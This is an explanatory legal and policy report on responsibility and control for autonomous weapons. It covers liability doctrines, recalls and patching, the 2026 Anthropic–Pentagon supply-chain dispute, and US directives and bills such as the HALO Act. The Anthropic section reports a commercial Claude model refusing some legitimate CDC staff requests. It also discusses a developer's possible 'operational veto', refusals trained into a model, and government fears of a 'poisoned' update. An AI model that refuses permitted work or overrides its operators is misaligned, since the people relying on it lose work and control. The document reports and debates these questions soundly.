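Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a military commander can be guilty because of crimes that subordinates committed. Prosecutors have to show that the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits autonomous weapons poorly because a weapon cannot commit a crime. If the operator committed no crime either, there was none for the commander to prevent or punish, however careless the commander was. Prosecutors would then have to charge the commander over the decision to use the weapon, which would require proving intent or recklessness.

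**State responsibility.** A state is responsible when its armed forces breach its obligations, even if they exceed their orders. A claimant doesn't need to identify a guilty individual but must prove a breach, such as a failure to take feasible precautions. A careful force that makes a reasonable mistake may not have committed one. The usual remedy is compensation paid by one government to another, rather than imprisonment of individuals.

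A state may be immune when victims sue it in its own courts. After a US warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board, relatives sued the United States for negligence and several companies for design defects in the ship's Aegis air defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit thought courts were competent to hear such a case but upheld its dismissal. American law preserves the government's immunity for combat activities in time of war, and the court held that this applies even if the crew was negligent. It reasoned that Congress did not want members of the armed forces to worry about lawsuits while making life-or-death decisions.

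**The manufacturer's civil liability.** An injured person can try to show that a defective product caused the harm. In the United States, the company may have a defence from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). A Marine copilot survived a helicopter crash at sea but drowned, and his father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a company is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if:

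1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications,
2. the equipment conformed to them, and
3. the company warned the government of dangers that the company knew about and the government did not.

Without the third condition, companies would have an incentive to hide risks, since they might lose the contract if they disclosed them. But the condition covers only dangers the company knew about. Justice Brennan objected in his dissent that a company could escape liability for a blatant defect because it had failed to notice it, perhaps after no more than a "rubber stamp" from a procurement officer.

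The defence would generally not protect a company that sold the government a stock model, because no official considered the feature at issue. In another of the Court's examples, an air conditioner manufacturer can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature if the government specified the cooling capacity but not the construction. A contract that specifies how often a classifier must recognise tanks, but leaves the training data to the company, looks more like the air conditioner contract than the helicopter contract. Software that departs from the approved design would arguably fail the second condition, though the Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* notes that lower courts have had to work out whether the defence covers manufacturing defects at all.

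Working in a war zone does not protect a company from all lawsuits either. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), a soldier severely injured by a suicide bomber at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan sued Fluor, whose subcontractor employed the bomber on the base. The Army had found that Fluor failed to supervise the bomber properly. The U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to overturn a ruling that had barred the lawsuit, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct the soldier complained of. Justice Alito warned in dissent that such trials could require commanders to defend wartime decisions in front of a jury. That would be a serious problem in a case about targeting software, where the company would probably blame the limits that officers set.

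### Four seconds to stop a launch

Suppose an air defence battery is protecting a depot in automatic mode. Its software classifies an approaching aircraft as an attack drone and gives the operator four seconds to stop the launch. The operator does nothing, and the missile destroys a light aircraft carrying three civilians. If a stop order takes 0.1 seconds to reach the launcher and the launcher needs 0.4 seconds to respond, the operator has 3.5 seconds to notice the alert, check it and decide.

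The operator is probably not guilty of a war crime, because they honestly believed that the aircraft was a drone. In that case, the commander is not liable under command responsibility either, because no subordinate committed a crime. The state is responsible if it failed to take feasible precautions, such as checking the aircraft's civilian transponder signal. The manufacturer's liability depends mainly on who approved the design and who knew about its faults.

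If an earlier test had shown that the software mistakes slow light aircraft for drones, responsibility would depend on who knew about the test and who set the limits.

| Variation | Operator | Commander | State | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in the military knew, and the manufacturer hid the test | No crime | No crime | Depends on whether its own testing was adequate | Loses the *Boyle* defence |
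| The manufacturer warned the ministry, which did not tell the unit | No crime | Probably no crime | Strong case against it | Probably protected if it met precise specifications |
| The commander knew and allowed automatic fire near a civilian air route | No crime | Possibly reckless | Strong case against it | Protected only if it met precise specifications and had warned the government |
| The operator knew, recognised a light aircraft and let the launch proceed | Possibly intentional or reckless | Guilty only if the commander should have known and failed to act | Strong case against it | Can argue that the operator caused the deaths |
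| The manufacturer set the limits and no official reviewed them | No crime | Possibly negligent for not checking | Depends on whether it should have reviewed them | Weak defence, since nobody approved precise specifications |

The law encourages the manufacturer to warn the ministry, but that warning may leave the victims' families with nobody to sue. The company can cite the warning in its defense, and the government can claim immunity for combat. The state may still owe compensation under international law, but the families would usually depend on their own government to pursue the claim.

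In the second variation, the ministry knows about the fault and the commander knows about the air route, but neither knows about both. A prosecutor may therefore be unable to prove that either was reckless, but a claim against the state can combine their failures. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants new treaty rules with enforceable obligations for states and liability for the companies that build the weapons, and this kind of case is a good argument for both.

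### The moral crumple zone

Even with these legal findings, the operator could still take most of the blame in practice. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator nearest to an automated system may take the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

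According to Hawley, an Army board recommended a reprimand after Patriot missiles shot down the F/A-18. That reprimand may be an example, if the crew never knew there was a mistake to correct.

A stop button can make it even easier to blame the operator. Investigators would otherwise ask who switched on the automatic mode and why it treated light aircraft as drones, but a log with the operator's name and no stop command gives them a much simpler explanation. A manufacturer or ministry could add a button that hardly ever works in time and still benefit from having an operator to blame.

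But removing the button would also remove the chance of saving the aircraft, and it is fair to hold an operator responsible for ignoring a clear picture if they had a minute to look at it. Investigators could tell these cases apart by replaying the alert to other trained crews who don't know what happened. If only two crews in twenty stop the launch, the operator's failure to stop it is very weak evidence of carelessness, but it is stronger evidence if eighteen do. Militaries should run this test before deployment, because a button that most crews cannot use in time should not count as a safeguard.

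### Naming a commander in advance

Some proposals, such as the HALO Act with its "designated commander," would require naming the responsible person before anyone uses the weapon. Existing law already makes commanders responsible for a good deal, so naming one is useful mainly for the evidence and authority that come with the designation.

A commander who signs for a weapon after reading its test results can hardly claim later not to have known about a fault recorded in them. In the air defence case, this could make it possible to prove recklessness that could otherwise only be suspected. The signature also establishes which of several officers had to check the limits, and it gives that officer a strong personal reason to refuse a weapon that seems unsafe. Champagne and Tonkens expect much of the benefit to come from this incentive.

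But naming someone does not change what a prosecutor has to prove. If the fault was unforeseeable, a commander's signature does not prove intent, and punishing the commander as though it did would only shift the misplaced blame one rank higher. This risk is greatest when a junior officer has to sign for a system that more senior people chose, and has to do so under a deadline and without access to the manufacturer's fault reports.

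The campaign group Stop Killer Robots told United Nations negotiators in March 2026 that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) applies this to people who use autonomous weapons generally, and it seems right about named commanders in particular. They need the power to refuse a launch, narrow the limits or withdraw the weapon, and they need to be told of every known fault. A new software version should cancel the commander's signature, since the commander agreed to answer for a different system. Investigators should examine the named commander in addition to the other people they would examine, so that a ministry that ignored a warning cannot use the signature to close the case.

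## What developers control in production, updates and use

A named commander who must be told of every known fault relies on the developer to report it. Developers also have direct control over weapons, but mostly over units they have not yet built or updated. A weapon that a military already owns usually keeps working, at least for a while, whatever its maker does.

### Where a developer can act

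The speeds in this table are rough, since they depend on the contract and the platform.

| Point of control | What the developer can halt | How fast | What fielded systems go on doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design authority | Changes to the design that it has not approved | At once, for changes still awaiting approval | Everything they did before |
| Production line | New units | Hours or days | Everything, but nobody replaces losses |
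| Software release | A new version | At once, before release | Running the old version, with its faults |
| Updates and spare parts | Repairs and new data | Weeks or months before crews notice | Operating, in shrinking numbers |
| Hosted access to an AI model | The model's answers | Seconds | Anything that does not need the model |
| Contract terms on use | Nothing directly | Months, if the dispute goes to court | Whatever their users order |

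Design authority is the right to approve a design and every later change to it. The manufacturer often holds it in practice because it owns the drawings and source code, but a government can buy enough rights to make changes itself. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the US Department of Defense had a coherent published strategy for acquiring such rights in military AI, then undermined it with threats and punitive measures.

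A developer has the fastest control when it hosts the model itself. If a military headquarters queries a model on the company's servers, the company can cut off access by closing the account. It loses this power once it hands over a copy that the military runs on its own computers. A munition that has to work under jamming can hardly depend on a distant server, so hosted models are more likely to be used for planning and intelligence than for the final seconds of an attack.

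A contract term cannot by itself stop a military from breaking it. The developer has to find out about the breach and then object, sue or refuse to renew, and it may never find out if the system runs on a classified network.

### Stopping production after a fault

Suppose a company that makes armed drones learns that one batch of flight controllers fails in cold weather. Its managers can stop the production line the same day. The government can refuse deliveries, and a standard clause in US contracts lets a contracting officer halt the work for 90 days, or longer if the company agrees. But normally only the military chain of command can ground the drones that a brigade is already flying.

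In September 2022 the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35 fighters after learning that a magnet in the aircraft contained a Chinese alloy, which broke US procurement rules. It began accepting them again about a month later under a waiver. Officials did not consider the magnet a danger, so the F-35s already in service kept flying.

If the fault is dangerous, someone has to find the affected units. Configuration records list the parts, batch numbers and software version of each unit by its serial number. Say the company has delivered 2,000 drones, 300 of them with controllers from the bad batch. Army workshops have since replaced the controllers in 40 of the 300 and fitted spares from the bad batch to 25 older drones. That leaves 285 drones at risk (300 − 40 + 25). A recall based only on the factory's records would bring in 40 sound drones and miss 25 faulty ones. With no records, the army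 would have to inspect all 2,000.

A recall cannot start if the manufacturer does not disclose a known fault. South Africa's defence minister alleged that this happened with the gun pins at Lohatla.

Fixing a software fault requires no new parts, but a patch can still take a long time to reach a deployed force. The developer has to reproduce the fault, then write and test a fix, and a significant change may require another review of the weapon. The developer then digitally signs the patch so that drones accept only the genuine version. Some units can download it, while others have to carry it to each drone on a storage device. Technicians install it between missions and report the new version number to keep the configuration records current.

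If writing and testing the patch take 30 days, and half of the unpatched drones receive it every two weeks after that, 125 of the 2,000 will still have the old software 86 days after the company found the fault. Until a drone is patched, commanders can ground it or restrict its use, for example by keeping a drone that mistakes buses for trucks away from roads. Updating every drone on the same day would be faster, but any new fault in the patch would reach them all at once.

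### Drones that no developer controls

All of this assumes a developer who knows the design and can reach the customers. This is true of the F-35, since the Pentagon can buy the aircraft only from Lockheed Martin and its engine only from Pratt & Whitney. It is often untrue of cheap attack drones, which a small workshop can assemble from commercial motors, cameras and radios and run on open-source flight software.

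The volunteers who maintain that software can publish a fix, but they can't force anyone to install it, and they can't take back the copies people already have. Component makers have little more control. Nvidia has no obvious way to remove the targeting code that others loaded onto its computers in Russian attack drones. Even the maker of a complete drone may only be able to stop selling it. The Chinese company DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both armies kept flying its drones.

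No foreign supplier can switch these drones off or withhold updates, which is an advantage for an army. But if a batch has a dangerous fault, nobody may have the records to identify the affected drones, and one workshop may correct a fault that many others never hear about. The military that uses the drones has to issue any recall itself, and it would need to keep its own configuration records to do so.

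### The F-35 "kill switch"

In March 2025, after the United States paused military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it, some Europeans asked whether Washington could also disable the F-35s it had sold to its allies. The Pentagon's F-35 office denied that the aircraft had a "kill switch", as did Belgian and Swiss defence officials. Nobody has publicly produced evidence of one. The denials don't completely settle the question, because most buyers cannot inspect all of the aircraft's source code.

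The buyers' dependence on the United States is much better established. Buyers need American software updates, spare parts from a shared supply system, and mission data files, which help the aircraft's sensors recognise enemy radars and other threats. American laboratories play a large part in preparing these files. An aircraft with an old file can still take off, but its pilot may not get a correct warning about a new type of radar.

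Losing a supplier's support would ground a fleet more slowly than a remote off command, which could stop an aircraft the same day. If a supplier stopped sending parts to a fleet of 100 aircraft, and each month 5% of those still flying were grounded for lack of a part, 95 could fly after one month and about 54 after a year (100 × 0.95¹²). Mechanics could slow the decline by taking parts from grounded aircraft.

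The remedies also conflict. A buyer who feared a remote command could cut every connection between its aircraft and the United States, but this would also stop the updates, and the fleet would decline sooner. A buyer more worried about dependence should stockpile parts and negotiate the right to modify the software, as Israel has done to some extent. This seems the better use of money for most European buyers, since they certainly depend on American parts and updates, while a remote shutdown switch may not exist.

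### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a similar dispute about an AI model reached the courts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. The contract terms for the military version allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

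In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and he offered to help the department move to another supplier.

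The department objected to any supplier setting such limits. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but the department had many other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or the department might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that military decisions belong to the department, not private companies, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

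On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and that he was directing the department to designate it a supply chain risk. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, although government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this. The formal designations, under two laws, are dated 3 March.

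### Who could switch Claude off

Michael set out the department's case in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic's terms would give it an "operational veto" and that it could try to disable the model or alter its behaviour during a military operation. In a court declaration on 17 March, he said the company's leaders were "reasonably likely" to do so. A week later he discussed only the risk from model updates. At the summary judgment stage, the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern", and warned instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version.

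Miller and Swift (2026) reported in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* that Anthropic told an appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch". In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model on the department's systems or see what users ask it. A deployed model does not change by itself. To change it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before they approve it. The court found that the government did not rebut this evidence.

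On this evidence, Anthropic's control over the military version of Claude was much closer to a manufacturer's control over a weapon it has delivered than to a company's control over a service it hosts. Anthropic could withhold the next version, but the department could keep using the current one.

Training, however, gives a developer another kind of influence, because a model can refuse a task without anyone at the company acting. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. Testing can find common refusals. If a model refused none of 2,995 test requests, a tester could be 95% confident that it refuses fewer than one in 1,000 requests of that kind, by the same arithmetic as for flight termination. But the tests would provide little evidence of how the model would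 respond to an unusual request in a crisis.

The best evidence for an operational veto is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He says Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the company's two limits. The district court understood this as an offer to relax the limits, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy. Both descriptions can be accurate. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing a refusal, but an officer who kept to the contract would still have had to wait for the company's answer.

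The parties also disagree about an occasion when an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. The court found no sign that the company tried to stop that use, and Amodei told the department he did not object to it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court took a harsher view and relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms.

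### Where the litigation stands

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. It won in California on 27 August and lost 2–1 in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes the appeals court's reasoning.

| Question | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Which law did the government use? | Section 3252, on national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
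| Whose interference counts? | That of an "adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Must there be a bad motive? | Yes, and open bargaining over terms is not sabotage | No, and training a model to refuse tasks can "manipulate" it |
| Did the government have to try milder measures? | It had not properly considered them | It could reasonably choose a "clean break" |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
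| What happened to the designation? | The court set it aside | The court upheld it |

The wording of the two laws explains much of the difference, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that the California court could reasonably find no bad motive. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the wording does not explain why the courts disagreed about the government's reasons for acting, since both worked from the same facts and record.

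Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the D.C. Circuit considered it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply updates. The court did not need to find that Anthropic could reach a deployed model, a claim the government had by then abandoned. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, because it follows words such as "sabotage". Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

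A permanent injunction blocks the designation that the California court rejected, but the other designation remains in force, so contractors can still be required to remove Claude from their work for the department. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

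### Should a private firm have a veto?

"Veto" can mean refusing to sell, selling on conditions, or cutting off a system during an operation, and the arguments against some of these are much stronger than the arguments against others. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, criticises the California decision on behalf of a conservative think tank, but accepts that a company may decline the government's business. He objects to a vendor that supplies a critical system and "reserves control over lawful military uses".

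The democratic objection to company control is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Hegseth made this point when he wrote that the fate of the armed forces was not for "unelected tech executives" to decide. The objection is strong when a company overrules a commander during a battle, but weaker when the company states its condition before the sale, because officials can reject the offer and buy from someone else. If only one company could supply a vital system, though, its conditions would start to work like public policy.

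Reliability in wartime is the department's best practical argument. A unit that has built its planning around a model cannot replace it quickly, and the department told the D.C. Circuit that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. This is a good reason to forbid remote shutdowns, as the June memorandum on military AI already directs agencies to do in their contracts, and to require suppliers to disclose the refusals they train into a model. The argument does not show that a supplier must agree to every lawful use, because commanders can plan around a clear limit if they know about it beforehand.

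Anthropic defended its proposed limits on weapons mainly by citing its expertise. Amodei wrote that the limits came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail, not from second-guessing how the department runs operations. Developers often know about failures that a buyer's tests would miss. But Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, so it knew the model much better than the missions. A limit justified by unreliability should end once independent tests show that the model is reliable enough. The limit on surveillance depends more on values, and technical expertise does little to support it.

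"All lawful uses" is a broader permission than it may sound. Existing law restricts how people may attack, but no treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, and a department can rewrite its own policy. A company's conditions may therefore be among the few specific limits that exist. They are a poor substitute for legislation, because they bind only the company's own customers and the company can drop them when its leaders or finances change. A company's refusal may keep its model out of a weapon without preventing the weapon from being built. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

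Anthropic argues that the D.C. Circuit's ruling exposes American companies to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and Catholic theologians have supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

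The ruling may also discourage developers from keeping the controls that make repairs possible. On National Law Review's reading, the government could now designate a software company a supply chain risk simply because it can push updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Contracts could ease this problem by letting the developer send a signed update but making the military responsible for installing it and accountable for any delay.

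## United States directives and bills

The rules on what an American weapon must be able to do come mainly from the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, which the department first issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023. The directive is policy, not law. A deputy secretary of defense approved the current version, and a successor could replace it in the same way. In 2026, after the department's dispute with Anthropic, members of Congress introduced at least six bills that would write parts of the directive into statute or go beyond it.

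### What the directive requires

The directive is best known for requiring designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard has never had a clear definition, as Liang notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Other clauses in the directive are more specific.

One clause requires testing to provide sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and area that match what its commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't do this, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. A munition that has lost its radio link can't get input, so it must stop when it reaches a limit, but the clause doesn't require it to stop when it loses the link. If the commander authorised a two-hour search, a munition without a link could still strike at minute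 ninety and be within the time limit.

Another clause requires "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". It sets no response time or success rate, so a procedure that takes ten seconds could satisfy it, even on a fast-firing gun.

The directive also calls for technology and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree that suits the possible consequences of a mistake. This provision is weaker than a duty to keep an accountability log, because it does not require anyone to record each engagement or specify how long to keep the records. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, can require programmes to collect data after initial operational testing, mainly to check that later changes have not degraded safety features rather than to investigate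 a strike.

### Whether every weapon needs an override

The directive repeats five ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in February 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" includes "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

On its own, this seems to require an override on every weapon that uses AI. A munition that loses contact and circles over the wrong village is showing unintended behaviour, but nobody can deactivate it.

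The rest of the directive, however, suggests that not every autonomous weapon needs an override. In its glossary, autonomous weapon systems include, but are "not limited to", operator-supervised ones, which are the ones with an override, so the category must also contain weapons without one. The directive also exempts some "operator-supervised" defensive weapons from senior review, and the term would be redundant there if every autonomous weapon needed a supervisor.

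The two can be reconciled because the principle does not specify who must be able to deactivate a system, or when. The department could argue that it meets the principle with software that aborts an attack by itself, or by grounding the remaining munitions after the first one goes wrong. This is probably the best reading of the text as a whole, but it makes "governable" a much weaker promise than it sounds, because grounding the remaining munitions would not protect the people endangered by the first.

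### Reviews, waiver and exclusions

The main safeguard for a weapon without an override is two reviews by senior officials. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the design. They verify, among other things, that it allows for human judgement, keeps to its limits and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the one for research and engineering in a second review. The officials must then verify that testing has demonstrated these qualities and that the military can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

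Semi-autonomous weapons do not need these reviews. Neither do operator-supervised weapons that protect crewed ships or bases from sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects and not people. A ship's gun like the Phalanx is therefore exempt, while a munition that selects and attacks tanks on its own needs both reviews.

An approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" and take it outside the original approval. Adding trucks to a tank classifier's targets probably meets this test, while retraining it on better pictures of the same tank probably doesn't. The directive sets no threshold for "substantially", so a series of small updates could produce a very different weapon without any one of them triggering a review. A separate duty to monitor for changes that need more testing reduces this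 risk, but the extra tests don't necessarily lead to another decision by senior officials.

The deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need, and the clause sets no time limit on a waiver. Congress learns of waivers through the annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons required by section 1066 of the defence policy act for fiscal 2025. A weapon with a waiver must still meet the design requirements on human judgement, limits and deactivation, but the senior officials would no longer have to check that it does.

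The directive excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. It probably does not cover an attack drone on a fibre-optic cable if the pilot flies the drone all the way to the target, or an unarmed drone boat, even though such a boat can capsize another. The exclusion of systems that are not weapons matters most, because it may well apply to software that only recommends targets, as Maven did before the strike on the school in Minab.

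### What changed in 2026

Liang thinks Secretary Hegseth's January memorandum on "any lawful use" of AI implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. Human Rights Watch went further, concluding that it had apparently changed the human judgment standard.

The standard seems to still be in place, at least formally. In June the president treated the directive as still needing an update. In July, Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) still described "appropriate levels of human judgment" as existing policy. Human Rights Watch may be right about the direction of policy even so, because a department can formally keep a standard while applying it more loosely.

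Section 3(a) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the update to the directive, also requires an annual review. It refers to rapidly evolving AI and respect for the chain of command, but does not mention human judgement. The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. The deadline for the update passed in September, but no new text appears to be public.

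The department is reorganising around these weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command and an interim effort called Project Agincourt (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). The department will test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat.

The directive requires the second senior review before "fielding", which it defines as making a weapon, including a prototype, available for operational use rather than testing. This creates a problem when a weapon is tested in combat. A prototype that attacks enemy soldiers is surely in operational use, even if its developers also hope to learn from it. On that reading, it needs the review or a waiver first. But an official in a hurry could try to classify the mission as a test.

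### The HALO Act

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act of 2026* on 8 June. The bill covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend, prioritise or engage targets, and tightens many of the directive's requirements.

Under the HALO Act, a weapon that cannot stay within its limits must end the engagement. An operator and a commander must then both assess what was deficient and recommend changes before preparing to engage again. The directive lets the weapon continue as soon as an operator provides more input. The Act's stricter rule is practical for a gun on a ship, but it would usually end the mission of a munition with ten minutes of fuel.

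The bill also requires that operators have clear procedures to "activate, terminate, and disable all weapon system functions". Read literally, "all" would include an aircraft's flight controls. It would be safer to require a stop command that puts the weapon into a safe state. Like the directive, the bill sets no standard for how quickly or reliably the procedures must work.

Under its rule for degraded or lost communications, a weapon on an unmanned platform may not select and engage targets that an authorised operator has not "previously selected". This appears to allow a drone to finish an attack on the tank its pilot chose, but not to look for another. But the clause also lets an operator select "general classes or specific types of targets" beforehand. If selecting "tanks" at launch is enough, a munition that loses contact forty minutes later may keep finding and attacking tanks until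 its fuel runs out, and the rule would block very little. Schiff could fix this by deleting the reference to classes and types, so that only an individual target or a specific target group would count.

The bill requires records of target selection data, decision logic and the actions of operators and the commander, in enough detail for a review after the engagement. This is a clear improvement on requiring technology to be "auditable". But the clause does not mention raw sensor data, which investigators need to replay a classifier's decision, and it sets no minimum retention period.

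The chief weapons tester would keep a central repository of incidents, failures and unintended behaviour. It could link reports of failures that the crews involved see as isolated accidents, such as the sheared pins that the South African army found in other guns after the Lohatla accident.

Under the bill, tests "may include" checking whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement and can reject the system's recommendations. This check is one of the bill's most useful ideas, but it is optional. Given what happened to the Patriot crews in 2003, it ought to be compulsory for any weapon whose safety case relies on an operator.

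The act would take effect 180 days after it became law, and the secretary of defense would then have 180 days to review every covered system in use. The secretary must "immediately cease all use" of any system he cannot confirm is compliant. But the repair plan for that system must include any justification for "continued use of the system pending remediation", and another section requires reports every six months on non-compliant systems still in the field. The department's lawyers could use these clauses to argue that the ban is not absolute, so a waiver with an expiry date would be clearer.

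The exception for fast defence applies only when there is too little time for a person to authorise each interception and death or serious injury to anyone is not a reasonably foreseeable result. It covers systems used "exclusively" against incoming munitions such as rockets and missiles. Patriot also shoots at aircraft, so it would probably remain subject to the act. The exception also lists "unmanned aircraft systems". Schiff presumably meant defences against enemy drones, but the text can be read as exempting American drones that carry out such interceptions. Systems that qualify must still undergo the bill's testing, because the exception does not cover that section.

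### The highest-ranking officer in the chain

The HALO Act makes a "designated commander" accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, regardless of how much AI contributed to choosing the target. The Act defines this person as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command who has operational or administrative command authority over the weapon.

Suppose a lieutenant's platoon launches a loitering munition. The lieutenant answers to a captain, who answers to a lieutenant colonel, and so on up to the four-star officer who commands all American forces in the region. That officer has operational authority over the munition and is the highest-ranking person in the chain. A literal reading of the definition therefore makes that officer the designated commander for every covered weapon in the region. Administrative authority usually runs through the platoon's own service,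 so a second four-star officer might also fit the definition.

The designated commander must exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force" and carry out an independent review before a weapon attacks a previously unauthorised target. On the first day of the campaign against Iran, American forces hit a target about every 86 seconds. If one attack in ten had needed such a review, the commander would have faced one about every 14 minutes. The commander would have either approved the attacks without much thought or delegated the reviews, so the accountable person would not have been the one who made the decision.

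A four-star officer can withdraw a weapon from a whole region, and naming one as the accountable person makes it harder to blame a junior operator for a system that other people chose. But this officer is less likely than the captain to know about a fault in the test results or a civilian road near the target, so a prosecutor would find it harder to prove recklessness.

Schiff may have meant something narrower, perhaps the senior officer of the unit that uses the weapon, since it would be odd to identify a commander for each engagement if the answer were always the same. If so, the definition needs rewriting. A better candidate is the officer who authorises the launch and has the power to refuse it, narrow the limits or recall the weapon. Officials who approved the weapon despite a known fault would then answer separately for that decision.

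### Four other Senate bills

Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* focuses on design and testing. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* combines support for autonomy with a verification process. Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* is a short list of prohibitions. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* bans most autonomous weapons.

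| Bill | Power to stop | Monitoring | Records | Named responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | Operators can intervene or terminate "when appropriate given system design" | Supervision during the mission, with the same qualification | Target data, decision logic and operator actions | Commanders and operators in general |
| Coons and Reed | Operators keep a means to disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system | People "consistently monitor" deployed weapons, with exceptions | System data after initial testing, but no explicit duty to record engagements | Personnel in general |
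| Slotkin | None of its own | "Supervision" of lethal force | None of its own | Nobody for each attack, but the secretary must personally issue any waiver |
| Gillibrand | The responsible people have "authority and practical ability" to pause, override or terminate | Continuous monitoring after deployment | Logs kept for oversight and investigation | An identified decision-maker or chain, reported to Congress |

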